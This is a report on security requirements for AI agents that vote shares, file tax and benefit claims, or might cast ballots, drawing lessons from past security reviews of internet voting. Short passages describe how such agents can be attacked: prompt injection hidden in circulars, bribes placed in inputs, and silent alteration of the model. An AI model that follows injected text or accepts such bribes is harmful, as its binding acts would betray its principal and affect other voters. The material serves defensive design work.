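# Security requirements for AI agents that act with delegated civic or legal authority

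## Which decisions are being handed to AI agents, and who is involved

An AI agent with delegated civic or legal authority is software that takes official actions in somebody's name, such as voting their shares, filing their tax return or appealing against a refused benefit. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. The model is combined with instructions, a memory and tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a key for signing transactions. No sharp boundary separates these agents from ordinary chatbots. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) counts every language-model system with some autonomy and some access to tools as an agent, which includes most consumer chatbots because they can search the web.

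Whether an agent advises or acts matters for its security requirements. Bad advice does harm only if a person follows it, and that person has a chance to notice the mistake first. An agent that casts a vote itself has acted before anyone reads its reasons. Most of the systems described below give advice or draft text, and a person still takes the step that has legal effect. Some of the organisations behind them plan to delegate more of that step to the agents.

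### The parties

The same few parties turn up in every arrangement, whatever the decision:

- The *principal* is the person or body in whose name the agent acts.
- The *agent* is the language model together with its instructions, memory and tools.
- The *provider* is the company that trains or serves the model.
- The *operator* is the company or person that builds and runs the agent on top of the provider's model.
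- The *receiving body* is the authority, company or organisation that accepts the agent's act as the principal's own.
- The *mandate* is the recorded grant of authority: who may do what, within which limits, until when.

One organisation may fill several of these roles. Diia.AI, the assistant in Ukraine's public-services portal and app, uses Google's Gemini model, so Google is the provider, while the Ukrainian state is both operator and receiving body. *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) describes this kind of agent as deployed "by" government, and a citizen's own agent, such as a commercial agent sent to the tax office, as deployed "onto" it. Parazzoli and Monge point out that an office dealing with a citizen's own agent cannot choose the model, see the prompt or audit the reasoning, and cannot tell whether the citizen intended what the agent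 submitted. A government-run assistant also has a weakness for the principal, because the body that decides the request also runs the software that prepares it.

### How one party's act binds another

Under the law of agency, when a principal authorises someone to act, that person's acts within that authority bind the principal as if the principal had done them. A power of attorney is a document that grants such authority, often over money, property or dealings with officials. A proxy is either the authority to vote at a meeting on a member's behalf or the person who holds that authority. An act outside the authority normally does not bind the principal, but it can if the principal gave the other side good reason to think the authority existed. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The person acting owes the principal loyalty and care.

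In the United States, for example, investment advisers often have authority to vote their clients' shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates how they use it. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech from around the start of 2026, the director of the SEC's investment management division said, in a personal capacity, that an adviser "should cast ballots in the client's best interests, on an informed basis". The adviser and client can agree to narrow the adviser's voting responsibilities if the adviser fully discloses the terms and the client gives informed consent.

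According to Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, SEC guidance issued in December 2026 treats voting authority as implied when a contract grants broad discretion and does not mention voting. The guidance concerns human advisers, but a mandate for software carries a similar risk if it is drafted broadly, because it can include powers that nobody meant to give.

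These rules fit a language model poorly because it is not a legal person. It cannot owe loyalty or pay damages, so any liability has to fall on the principal, the operator or the provider. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that work inside a user's online accounts, treats the agent's authority as derived from the user's, so the agent has no right of its own to enter the platform. The open question is whether a user who may do something by hand may have a machine do the same thing. This is an academic argument, not settled law, and it leaves open who is responsible when the machine does something else. Australian government policy has a related gap. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), each of the policies it examines assumes that someone can identify, at the time of the act, the responsible person, the authority that person gave and the data the agent used. A tax office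 today has no routine way to identify any of these for an agent that a citizen has configured at home.

### Shareholder votes

Large investors vote on tens of thousands of proposals a year, and many have relied on proxy advisers, firms such as ISS and Glass Lewis that research company ballots and recommend how to vote. JPMorgan's asset-management arm has replaced proxy advisers with software for most US purposes. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the bank would use an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, to manage US votes, analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers.

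J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes the kind of work Proxy IQ does as advisory. AI helps to assess filings, aggregate data and summarise research, while stewardship specialists and investment staff decide the votes. Since 1 April 2026 the firm has used no outside proxy adviser's research in the US, except where a conflict of interest or a regulation requires it. How much staff add by making the final decision depends on how much time they have for it. In 2025 the firm voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings worldwide, with 31 stewardship specialists working alongside its portfolio managers and analysts. It also intends to add vote execution to its internal voting tool. The tool may only transmit choices staff have already made, but the change would put the summary, the recommendation and the submission in one system.

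The SEC's investment management director would welcome more of this. In the SEC speech, the director imagined an agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, compares them with an adviser's stated values and produces recommendations almost for free, and added that agents' "output needs to be reviewed". This is the regulator's closest statement on the subject, and it also covers only advice.

Individual investors are gaining votes that they could hand to an agent. Under pass-through voting, a fund's investors state a preference or choose from a menu of voting policies, and the fund votes its shares in proportion to their choices. Almazora reports that Vanguard's programme had 507,000 participants with $151.3 billion in assets at the end of July 2026, up from 82,000 participants and $9 billion a year earlier, and that more than 900 US funds offered something similar. Participants choose a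 policy once and leave it as a standing instruction. No AI agent is involved, but an investor could have one choose the policy, or vote on each proposal if the fund allowed it.

### Votes in online organisations

Agents come closest to voting on their own in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is an online organisation whose members hold digital tokens, use them to vote on proposals and often keep a common treasury. Software on a blockchain carries out the results of the votes. Members routinely delegate their voting power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) explains that they can do so while keeping the money their tokens represent, and can revoke or reassign the power at any time. This mechanism does not require the delegate to be human. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that agents in one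 network, UOMI, already cast tokenholders' votes according to rules fixed in advance on the blockchain.

The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has published a more ambitious plan. Holders of NEAR tokens govern through a system called House of Stake, in which, as NEAR's *About the House of Stake category* sets out, they lock up tokens to gain voting power and a committee screens proposals before the vote. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* has three steps:

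1. A dashboard that evaluates proposals and helps people to review them, due in the last quarter of 2025.
2. A delegate agent that votes on the basis of those evaluations, due in the first quarter of 2026. Users could copy it and adapt it to their own criteria.
3. A manager agent that adds and removes members of groups within the organisation, due in the second quarter of 2026. It would decide who makes decisions, and leave the decisions to them.

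The foundation's team delivered the first step, the dashboard, as an early test version. A later post in Kent's forum thread, *House of Stake Updates*, apparently from late November 2025, lists it as the first AI governance product and asks for feedback. It is unclear whether the voting delegate followed, since no announcement of its launch is known eight months after its target quarter ended.

One commenter on the roadmap wrote that it was too early to rely on an agent with much voting power, and suggested limiting how much power members could delegate to it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) formalizes the same idea as a requirement that the voting power held by AI agents not exceed a set fraction of the total. According to the paper, no current DAO enforces such a limit.

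### Tax, benefits and official documents

Ukraine's Diia.AI is an agent in public use, though its powers are narrow. It began by issuing income certificates through a chat on the government portal. The mobile app version can also issue residence certificates for adults and children, notify people of traffic fines and send them a link to pay, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine). The agent acts when it issues a certificate, but this takes almost no judgement, and people still pay fines themselves. In September, a column in 24 Канал, *От цифрового к агентивному государству* (2026), also listed managing one's credit history among Diia.AI's functions.

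Usage figures suggest that people mostly ask Diia.AI questions. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the portal assistant and it had issued just over 6,000 certificates, about one for every 33 users, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). The ministry later said the app version had 3 million users in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026), but that figure does not show how many of them completed a task. EGAP's *Diia.AI on smartphones* describes the app agent as still in open beta testing.

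Australian officials expect citizens to use their own AI agents to deal with government. At a September 2026 conference covered in Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026), Mark Sawade, the Australian Taxation Office's chief information officer, described a future in which people ask an agent to fill out their tax return and the agent deals with the government's systems. Sawade and Jonathon Thorpe, deputy head of the benefits agency Services Australia, both said their agencies were a long way from allowing this. Thorpe named two obstacles, both concerning the agent's mandate. Agencies lack the "plumbing" to establish whose agent is contacting them, and nobody has settled what the government owes a person who set up an agent with poor limits.

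People already use AI to deal with public services, without waiting for infrastructure for agents, though they still do the last step themselves. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of surges in demand on public services that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. Some German social courts, for example, attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. In almost all the cases, a language model wrote the text and a human handled the rest of the process. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites alone. Because they included only surges that someone had attributed to AI, the collection cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. It is better evidence of how people use AI, and on that point it agrees with *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems can read and use government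 services. Parazzoli and Monge summarise its finding that, in each of 166 countries, AI systems describe services better than agents can operate them, and that the gap is no narrower in richer countries.

None of these deployments involves a public election. No public election is known to accept a ballot that an agent chose, but this is based on a lack of reports, not a survey of election law.

### Three cases

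Three cases cover the range of authority a principal might hand over. In Case A, an agent votes a person's shares. In Case B, an agent files tax and benefit claims and appeals if the office refuses one. In Case C, which is hypothetical, an agent casts a secret ballot in a public election.

| | Case A: shares | Case B: tax and benefits | Case C: secret ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving body | The company holding the meeting | The tax or benefits office, or an appeal body | The election authority |
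| Who may learn of the act | Possibly the public | The principal and the office | Nobody may link the ballot to the voter |
| Undoing an error | Usually possible until voting closes | Often possible by amendment or appeal | Impossible |
| A correct answer to check against | Rarely | Often | No |
| Position in late 2026 | AI advises, staff decide | AI drafts, people file | No known use |

The table understates the difficulty of keeping a vote secret in Case C. Only the voter knows a choice made alone in a booth, but if the voter uses an agent, the choice might also be found in the agent's records, and perhaps with the operator and the provider.

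Case B is in many respects the safest of the three, but an error can still do damage even when the law allows someone to correct it. The claimant has to notice the error before a deadline passes, and may go without money in the meantime.

### Why these acts differ from a purchase

Much of the practical experience with agents comes from shopping, booking and office work, and only part of it applies to civic and legal decisions. Someone whose agent buys the wrong printer can check it against the order, return it and bear any remaining loss. When agents' votes help elect a director or spend a DAO's treasury, the result binds every other member, including those who never dealt with an agent. The effect on other people is weaker in Case B, where it is mostly longer queues or higher public costs.

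There is also no order to compare the vote with. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's voting record gives some idea of how often informed people disagree. In 2025 the firm voted some of its shares one way and some another on 2,198 proposals, including ones on executive pay at Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. If a firm with shared research and one set of guidelines can vote both ways on a proposal, an auditor cannot judge an agent's vote right or wrong from the vote alone. The auditor has to check how the agent reached its decision and whether the mandate allowed it.

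Thousands of principals may use agents that run on the same model. A flaw in that model would push all their votes in the same direction, whereas the separate mistakes of thousands of people would partly cancel out. Proxy advisers offer a precedent. In the SEC speech, the director complained that a few such firms could sway companies without buying a share, because investment advisers adopted their recommendations as default settings and rarely made the effort to override them. The complaint is part of a political campaign against those firms, and they would dispute it. But defaults that are rarely overridden can sway votes without any political motive, and a shared model could have the same effect with fewer people in a position to notice.

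An attacker can exploit such an agent without stealing the principal's password. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads, such as a paragraph in a shareholder circular, that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. A bribe through inputs is text in the same kind of material that offers a benefit in return for a particular decision. Silent alteration is a change to the agent's model, instructions or serving that nobody tells the principal about. It can happen without an attacker, and it means that the agent voting in November may no longer be the one the principal authorised in March.

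## What security reviews of internet voting found

Several governments have let citizens vote over the internet since the early 2000s, and computer scientists have examined many of the systems. Their reviews are the closest thing to a record of what goes wrong when people use software to carry out binding official acts. Later systems improved by adding identity cards, ways for voters to check their own ballots, and mathematical proofs of the count. But each time, reviewers still found some device, company or staff member that could change votes without the voters finding out.

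### Two trials in the United States

The US Department of Defense planned to let overseas citizens and military personnel vote from home computers in 2004, through a system called SERVE. The department expected up to 100,000 votes from 50 counties in seven states. Its voting programme assembled a panel of experts to look for weaknesses. In *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004), four of the panel's members recommended shutting the project down.

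The reviewers of SERVE, an internet voting system, examined its design but did not attack a running system. Voters could not check that SERVE had stored the choice shown on the screen, so they had to trust the programmers, the staff and their own computers. The reviewers expected attacks through all three, as well as automated vote buying. They praised the vendor, Accenture, and attributed the security problems to the internet and home computers, which no redesign of SERVE could fix. They also warned that a seemingly successful trial would be weak evidence of security, because a well-hidden attack would go unnoticed.

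CBS News reported that the Pentagon was at first confident enough to proceed. About two weeks later, it dropped SERVE for the November election, citing "our inability to ensure the legitimacy of the votes" (Garamone, 2004, *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans*). Garamone also notes that the report came from only four of the ten experts asked to test the system. Accenture said that testing would continue.

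In 2010, Washington DC's election board published the source code of an internet voting system for overseas voters and invited anyone to attack it in a mock election. Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues gained almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours, as they report in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (2012). Voters uploaded each completed ballot as a file, and the server put part of the file's name into the command that encrypted the ballot. The programmers had enclosed the name in double quotation marks, where single ones would have been safe, so the server ran any command that an attacker hid in the name.

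The team replaced every stored ballot and set the server to replace later ones too. It could also read almost everyone's vote, because the software had left unencrypted copies in a temporary folder. The same folder contained a 937-page file of login letters for the real election, which was due to begin days later.

Officials took about 36 hours to respond, although the team had made the confirmation page play the University of Michigan's fight song. Their intrusion detection device could not read the encrypted traffic that carried the attack, and they learned of it from a mailing list, where somebody had asked what the tune was. The board then dropped online ballot return for that November. In a later report, it blamed an insufficiently tested new version of an outside component, but Wolchok and colleagues traced the flaw to what looked like the developers' own cut-down copy of that component.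 The server's logs showed only a handful of simple attempts by other testers, so without this team the trial would probably have ended with a clean result.

### Systems in live use

Estonia introduced internet voting nationwide in 2005 and has since used it in local and national elections. *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Halderman, Hursti and colleagues, 2014) reports a review of the system. Four of the researchers watched the October 2013 municipal elections as accredited observers. The team also interviewed the developers, read the published server code, reviewed nearly 20 hours of official video and built a copy of the system in a laboratory. The election authority had not published the code of the program that voters ran on their computers, so the researchers reverse-engineered the relevant parts.

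An Estonian voter signs an encrypted ballot with a national identity card and a PIN. For 30 minutes afterward, the voter can scan a code with a phone app to see which candidate the server has recorded. Researchers wrote malware that copied the PIN as the voter typed it, let the real vote go through, and waited until the voter could no longer check. It then cast a replacement vote if the card was still in the reader, or else the next time the voter inserted it. The malware exploited a safeguard that lets someone who voted under pressure vote again, under which Estonia counts only a person's last online ballot. A second version also infected the phone, where a fake checking app displayed the candidate the voter had chosen.

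The counting server has no network connection, so the researchers hid malware in the discs used to install its operating system. They also made the integrity check on the discs report the correct result. The malware then replaced votes as the server decrypted them, and no audit covered that step. The server attack took less than two person-weeks. The researchers carried it out in a laboratory, used software in place of the identity cards and the device that held the election key, and assumed that the attacker could get at the computer that wrote the discs.

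The observers' findings about the staff do not depend on such assumptions. One employee, working alone, made updates and backups that the rules required two people to make. Staff prepared the voting program that the public would use on a computer with a shortcut to a gambling site. When a technical fault stopped them from writing the results to a disc, they used somebody's personal USB stick while a member of the audience protested. Observers were present or official cameras were running each time.

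The Estonian election committee rejected the findings. *Our response to the National Election Committee's statement* (2014) quotes the committee as saying that six elections had passed without an incident that influenced the outcome. The committee also said that the researchers had found no new kinds of attack, that the attacks were not feasible in practice and that it had numerous safeguards. The researchers replied that the committee could not prove that the earlier results were sound and would not describe the safeguards. ERR News reported in *Government Calls Group's Criticism of National E-Voting System Unfair* that government representatives called the criticism unconstructive and possibly malicious. Six elections without a known incident are some evidence against crude attacks, but almost none against an attack designed to leave no trace. The SERVE reviewers had warned about the committee's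 first argument ten years earlier.

Researchers had much less access in New South Wales, where about 280,000 people used the iVote system in the March 2015 state election. For *The New South Wales iVote System*, Halderman and Teague (2015) worked without an invitation or the server code. They examined what the site sent to any visitor's browser and tried attacks on an official practice version. The main voting server was well configured, but the voting page loaded a script for visitor statistics from another company's server. That server accepted a weak form of encryption from the 1990s, whose keys an attacker could break in about seven hours for about $100.

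An attacker who controlled part of the network between a voter and that company, such as a Wi-Fi router, could swap the script for a malicious one. In the researchers' demonstration, the malicious script changed the vote before the browser encrypted it. The electoral commission removed the statistics script within a day of the warning, but by then people had cast about 66,000 votes on the vulnerable system. The last seat in the upper house was decided by 3,177 votes. Nobody has shown whether an attacker used the flaw.

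iVote did let voters telephone a separate service and hear their vote read back. But voters got the telephone number from the voting website, so an attacker who controlled the page could send them to a false service. The attacker could also give two like-minded voters the same login details, so that both heard the right vote, and use the spare registration to cast another. Researchers call this a clash attack. A voter who did hear the wrong vote had no evidence to offer, and officials could not tell that complaint from a mistake or a lie. Voters therefore had to trust the commission, its supplier Scytl, the verification service and, without knowing it, the statistics company's staff.

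The commission said the claims were overstated, according to Computerworld's *NSW Electoral Commission defends iVote system*. Its chief information officer, Ian Brightwell, argued that iVote's benefits outweighed its risks for "people we would otherwise fine if they did not vote", according to iTnews' *NSW Electoral Commission answers iVote critics*. This is a fair point about access, since voting is compulsory in the state, but it does not rebut the technical findings. EFF, a US digital-rights group, criticised officials for attacking the researchers instead of thanking them.

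In *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain* (2020), Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, of MIT, studied Voatz, a smartphone app that West Virginia had used for overseas voters in 2018. They could not examine the company's servers, so they reverse-engineered the Android app and built their own substitute for the servers. They found that an attacker who controlled the phone or the server could change or expose votes. Voatz objected that they had studied an old version of the app and never connected it to the real servers. The next month Trail of Bits, a security firm that Voatz had helped to commission, confirmed their findings.

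### False proofs in Switzerland

Swiss Post and Scytl tried to remove the need for this kind of trust. They designed their system to give a correct result as long as at least one of several separate server components followed the protocol. Each voter received a printed sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After voting, they compared the code the system sent back with the one on the sheet. The servers then shuffled the encrypted votes to separate them from the voters' names, and produced mathematical proofs that they had not changed any votes.

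Swiss rules require such a system's source code to be published and allow anyone to study it. Copies also circulated outside the official access agreement, and Lewis, Pereira and Teague used those. Their 2019 paper *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* showed that the proof of honest shuffling had a trapdoor, a secret value that lets anyone who knows it make a false proof that passes the check. An authority that knew the value could therefore alter votes without failing the check.

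They later joined Thomas Haines in describing further flaws. One of these, set out by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, affected the codes on the printed sheet. The program on the voter's computer had a secret number k and a public key K = g^k. It had to prove that a value F was equal to E^k, where E was the encrypted vote, without revealing k. The proof worked like this, leaving out some details:

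1. The program picks a random number a and computes B = (g^a, E^a).
2. It computes a challenge c = H(K, F, B), where H is a function whose output nobody can predict without running it.
3. It computes z = a + ck and sends c and z. The server uses them to recompute B and checks that it leads to the same c.

The proof is convincing only if every value must be fixed before c is calculated. The developers had left g and E out of the calculation of c, so a malicious program could choose the encrypted vote afterwards. It could submit a nonsense vote and still get the right codes back for the voter to see. The voter would accept the vote as correct before the servers decrypted it and found it invalid.

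Swiss Post was running a public hacking test at the time. PortSwigger's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts* reports that the test drew 173 submissions, of which the organisers confirmed 16, all in the lowest category of seriousness. Lewis, Pereira and Teague, who had not entered the test, found the three critical flaws. The contest mostly measured the ability to break into a server, which is a different skill from checking whether a proof is sound.

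The Swiss authorities reacted more constructively than those in Estonia or New South Wales. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the May 2019 vote and promised corrections and a new independent review. It also acknowledged that the first error had been found in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it, according to Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting*. The Swiss Federal Chancellery called the flaw significant in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019). Later that month it ordered a review of online voting, though it had no indication of manipulated votes in earlier ballots (*Federal Chancellery to review e-voting*).

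Scytl had also built key parts of iVote. The New South Wales commission said it was confident that one of the Swiss flaws was not relevant to its system. Teague later showed that this assessment was wrong, according to Computerworld's *Flaw in NSW’s iVote platform confirmed by researcher*. The commission had not been able to tell whether the technology it bought from Scytl shared the defect, and operators whose agents are built on one provider's model are in a similar position.

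### The 2026 statement against all internet voting

In January 2026, 21 computer scientists argued that these failures would recur in any system. They published their statement through a Princeton University research centre as Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*. Halderman, Jefferson, Simons, Specter and Teague all signed it, so it is partly the reviewers' own summing-up and only partly an independent opinion. The signers name three weaknesses:

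- Malware on the voter's phone or computer can send a different vote from the one the voter chose.
- Malware or insiders at the server can change votes.
- Malware at the election office can change votes, in systems where the office prints the online ballots for scanning.

The signers accept that paper ballots are not perfectly secure either. Their main argument is that one attacker anywhere in the world could change a very large number of online votes in a single attack. Large-scale fraud with postal ballots takes many separate acts, and they say that those who try it are usually caught and convicted. They think end-to-end verifiable systems, which let voters check that their votes were recorded and counted correctly, do not solve the problem, mainly because few voters check and those who find an error cannot prove it.

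The statement responded to VoteSecure, software that the company Free and Fair developed for Bradley Tusk's Mobile Voting Foundation. In November 2025, the foundation announced that VoteSecure put secure mobile voting "within reach". The signers object that VoteSecure is only a cryptographic core that somebody might one day build into a voting system. They also say that its checking procedure would allow automated vote buying, and they cite a clash attack on VoteSecure by Teague and Pereira. Halderman and Teague had described the same type of attack on iVote eleven years earlier.

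Joe Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman of Free and Fair had answered earlier criticism by writing that they shared many of the critics' goals, including resistance to coercion, but differed over "what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". The signers take this as an admission that the criticisms are accurate and that the developers know no better way. The developers concede less than that, but the quoted words do show that they accept some risk so that people can vote away from a polling station. The dispute is largely about whether that risk is also acceptable in a public election.

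### Where governments kept online voting

Governments have not all followed the researchers' advice. Barrat i Esteve, in *Online Voting*, a 2025 survey for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, sorts 22 countries as follows:

| Position in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Established use | Armenia, Canada, Estonia, United Arab Emirates |
| Reintroduced | France, Mexico, Switzerland |
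| Recently adopted | El Salvador, Oman, Panama, Philippines, Russia |
| Suspended | Australia, Ecuador, Finland, Netherlands, Norway, Pakistan, United States |
| Under discussion | Latvia, Nepal, South Korea |

Twelve countries were using online voting and seven had suspended it. The twelve include authoritarian states, where a working system is little evidence of an honest count. Most governments limit who may vote online. Armenia, which allows only small groups abroad to do so, received 500 online votes in 2021. France offers online voting only to citizens abroad. It stopped in 2017 because of the risk of cyberattacks, resumed in 2021, and had to repeat part of its 2022 parliamentary election because of problems with online voting. Even so, about 78% of the ballots from the constituencies concerned were cast online in the second round in 2024.

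Switzerland resumed trials in three cantons in 2023, with a cap on the share of voters who may take part. The cap limits how many votes an attacker can reach, though it does not make an attack harder. Citizens abroad and people with disabilities are exempt because they gain most from voting online. The government also replaced formal certification, which had missed the 2019 flaws, with reviews by outside experts.

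Estonia, the only country that offers online voting to everyone in every election, is the strongest counterexample to the statement. Barrat i Esteve reports that people who vote online there rarely go back to paper, and that voters can now check their own votes and others can check the count. When a reader complained that the statement ignored Estonia, one of the signers replied in the comments that the Estonian system depends on a trustworthy government and on national identity cards, which the United States lacks, and that malware on voters' devices could still defeat it. The signer also credited Estonia with long experience in withstanding Russian cyberattacks. Estonia has kept voters' confidence through twenty years of online elections, but that record can't establish whether anyone has ever changed votes unnoticed.

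Some critics of internet voting accept electronic votes if independent evidence backs them up. One of them, Teague, co-authored MERGE, a protocol for overseas military voters published in *Electronic Voting* (Duenas-Cid, Roenne and colleagues, 2026). Voters at a supervised polling place send an electronic record immediately and post a paper ballot. Officials can use the electronic record for preliminary results, but they do not trust it until the paper arrives and an audit compares the two. An agent's act could similarly take provisional effect at once and become final when the principal confirms it by another route.

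### What the findings require of an agent

The three weak points identified in the statement have direct counterparts for AI agents. The voter's device corresponds to the agent's runtime, which is the computer the agent runs on and its memory, tools and keys. The voting server corresponds to the provider, and the election office corresponds to the receiving body. The reviews also found weaknesses in outside code, proofs, complaints and testing. None of the reviews dealt with AI agents, so the requirements in the last column are inferred from their findings.

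| Voting system | Agent | What reviewers found | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's device | Runtime | Estonia: malware replaced a vote after the voter had checked it | The principal receives notice of every act, including later changes, through a channel the runtime cannot alter |
| Outside code on the voting page | Tools and plug-ins | New South Wales: a statistics script could change votes | The operator lists every component that can alter what the agent reads or submits, and removes any the task does not need |
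| Voting server | Provider | Estonia: malware on one server could change the whole online count | Someone other than the provider can check which model and instructions produced an act |
| Election office | Receiving body | Estonia: one employee did work assigned to two | The body returns a signed record of what it received, and no employee can change the original alone |
| Proof of the count | Logs and certificates | Switzerland: false proofs passed the check | Independent experts establish what each piece of evidence proves, and on what assumptions |
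| Complaints | Disputes about an act | New South Wales: voters could not prove an error | The principal keeps a record that would convince a third party |
| Security test | Test before use | Switzerland: the hacking test missed the critical flaws | Reviewers see the design and code, and test again after each change |

An operator could meet several of these requirements on paper and still fail. Estonia had a written two-person rule, and iVote had a separate verification service. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence from an ordinary working day, such as the log of the last ten updates with the names of both people who approved each one. Another test, suggested by the Washington trial, is to change one of the agent's acts without warning the operator and measure how long the operator takes to notice.

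### Where the comparison fails

Some of the hardest problems that the voting reviews found come from the secret ballot. Wolchok and colleagues contrast voting with online banking, where statements and detailed logs let customers find fraudulent payments and often let the bank reverse them. An election cannot keep such records without revealing how people voted. Most of this problem disappears in Case B, the tax and benefit claims, because the office already knows who the claimant is and can send back a full copy of what it received. The problem is also smaller in Case A, the shareholder vote, unless the principal has reasons to keep the vote private. In Case C, the public election, a full copy would let voters prove to a vote buyer how they voted.

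The signers of the 2026 statement compare internet voting with hand-marked paper, but the alternative to using an agent for a benefit claim is often the office's own web form, which already depends on a home computer and a server. For Case B, the question is how much risk the agent adds to the risk of using the web form.

Other differences make agents harder to secure than voting systems. An attack on the counting server can change a whole election result, but an attacker who targets voters' devices has to infect them one by one. An operator that runs thousands of agents on its own servers loses this protection, because one break-in could reach all of them. Agents' decisions are also harder to check afterwards. Officials who recount stored ballots should get the same totals, but a language model given the same documents twice may reach two different decisions, so a second run that disagrees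 with the first is weak evidence of tampering.

Voting software normally displays a candidate's name without interpreting it, so the words on a ballot do not affect how the software behaves. The Washington attack was a partial exception because it entered through the name of an uploaded file. The programmers could have prevented it by putting the right quotation marks around the name, so that the server treated it as data. An AI agent has to interpret a company's circular or a benefits letter to make a decision, and no similar use of quotation marks reliably protects it from prompt injection.

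The largest difference is that voting software only records a choice, while an agent makes one. An Estonian voter who opens the checking app knows which name should appear, but a shareholder who has left the decision to an agent has no expected choice to compare with the recorded vote. If hostile text has swayed the agent, every device and server may still transmit its vote correctly, and every check in the table may succeed. The agent's instructions therefore have to be specific enough that a bad decision can be recognized as violating them.

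## Writing and enforcing the grant of authority

An instruction such as "sort out my property tax" is more ambiguous than pressing a button on a tax form, which selects one definite act. An agent given that instruction has to work out what it may do from the sentence itself, and perhaps from a scanned letter. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in online, calls this ambiguity a main reason why agents need new forms of authorisation. A written mandate removes much of the ambiguity before the agent acts.

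### The fields of a mandate

A usable mandate has eight fields. The table fills them in for an example of Case B, in which a homeowner wants an agent to object to a property-tax bill. The disputed tax is the difference between the amount billed and the amount claimed as correct in the objection.

| Field | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who grants the authority, and how they proved their identity | The homeowner, who signed with a national identity card |
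| Agent | Which agent may act, who operates it and which key it signs with | One named agent from one named operator |
| Permitted acts | A complete list | File an objection to this year's bill; attach documents to it |
| Limits | Sums, numbers of acts and express bans | Disputed tax below €500; one filing; no settlement, withdrawal or payment |
| Expiry | When the authority ends, and by whose clock | 30 days after signing, by the tax office's clock |
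| Sub-delegation | Which tasks the agent may pass to other agents | Another agent may translate letters but not file anything |
| Notice | What the principal hears about, and by which route | The office sends a copy of every filing directly to the homeowner |
| Revocation | Who can cancel the mandate, and where | The homeowner, at the office, with effect from the next act |

Because the list of permitted acts is complete, the software would not be allowed to settle even without the explicit ban. The ban is included to warn the office, which might otherwise assume that whoever files an objection may also settle it.

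Few people will write such a record themselves. South suggests that AI could translate a plain instruction into formal rules, so that the principal approves the instruction and the software enforces the rules. But a principal who has read only the instruction will not notice a bad translation. It would be safer to show the principal the rules, in standard wording that ordinary software generates from each field.

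### Fixed rules and discretion

A mandate can fix the decision in advance, let the agent choose within limits, or let it choose what it judges the principal would want.

A shareholder's standing voting instruction is a fixed rule. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, reports that individual US investors vote at a rate of about 30%, compared with roughly 77% for institutions. Several companies want to raise individual turnout by letting shareholders give one instruction to vote with the board's recommendations at every meeting. SEC staff first cleared such a programme for Exxon Mobil in September 2025. They sent similar letters to Goldman Sachs and Tesla in late September 2026, and said that any company running its programme the same way as Tesla could rely on Tesla's letter. Goldman's shareholders can still change their vote on a single proposal or leave the programme.

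Anyone who has the board's recommendations and the recorded votes can check whether the company followed such an instruction. But the shareholder signs before the board has made its recommendations, so the board makes the real decision. James McRitchie, an activist investor, called the programmes "blatantly one-sided" and wanted investors to be able to base instructions on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. SEC staff answered on 8 October that companies need not offer any alternative to following the board, but that a programme could, with certain caveats, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. If that third party used an AI agent, the instruction would look like a fixed rule but give the agent open discretion.

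McRitchie's two examples would produce different kinds of mandate. "Vote against any pay package above $20 million" is a fixed rule that simple software can apply. "Support climate protection" requires judgement, so the principal would have to limit its scope, for example by listing the types of proposal it covers and telling the agent to abstain on the rest. In the tax example, the agent has bounded discretion. It chooses the arguments and evidence but does not decide whether to settle.

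People routinely give human representatives open discretion. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives four reasons why the same trust is riskier with software:

- A person who approves something can be questioned and punished, while an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility.
- Agents produce work faster than existing procedures can review it.
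- Anyone who can influence what an agent reads may be able to steer it.
- People often say when they are unsure, while a language model sounds much the same whether or not it has good grounds.

A mandate should use fixed rules where the principal can state them, and require the agent to stop and report when it meets a case the rules do not cover.

### How the receiving body checks the mandate

Many agents use their principal's password or logged-in session, which South calls impersonation. The tax office's records would then show that the homeowner filed the objection, with no sign that an agent did it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that sharing passwords with agents has quickly become common.

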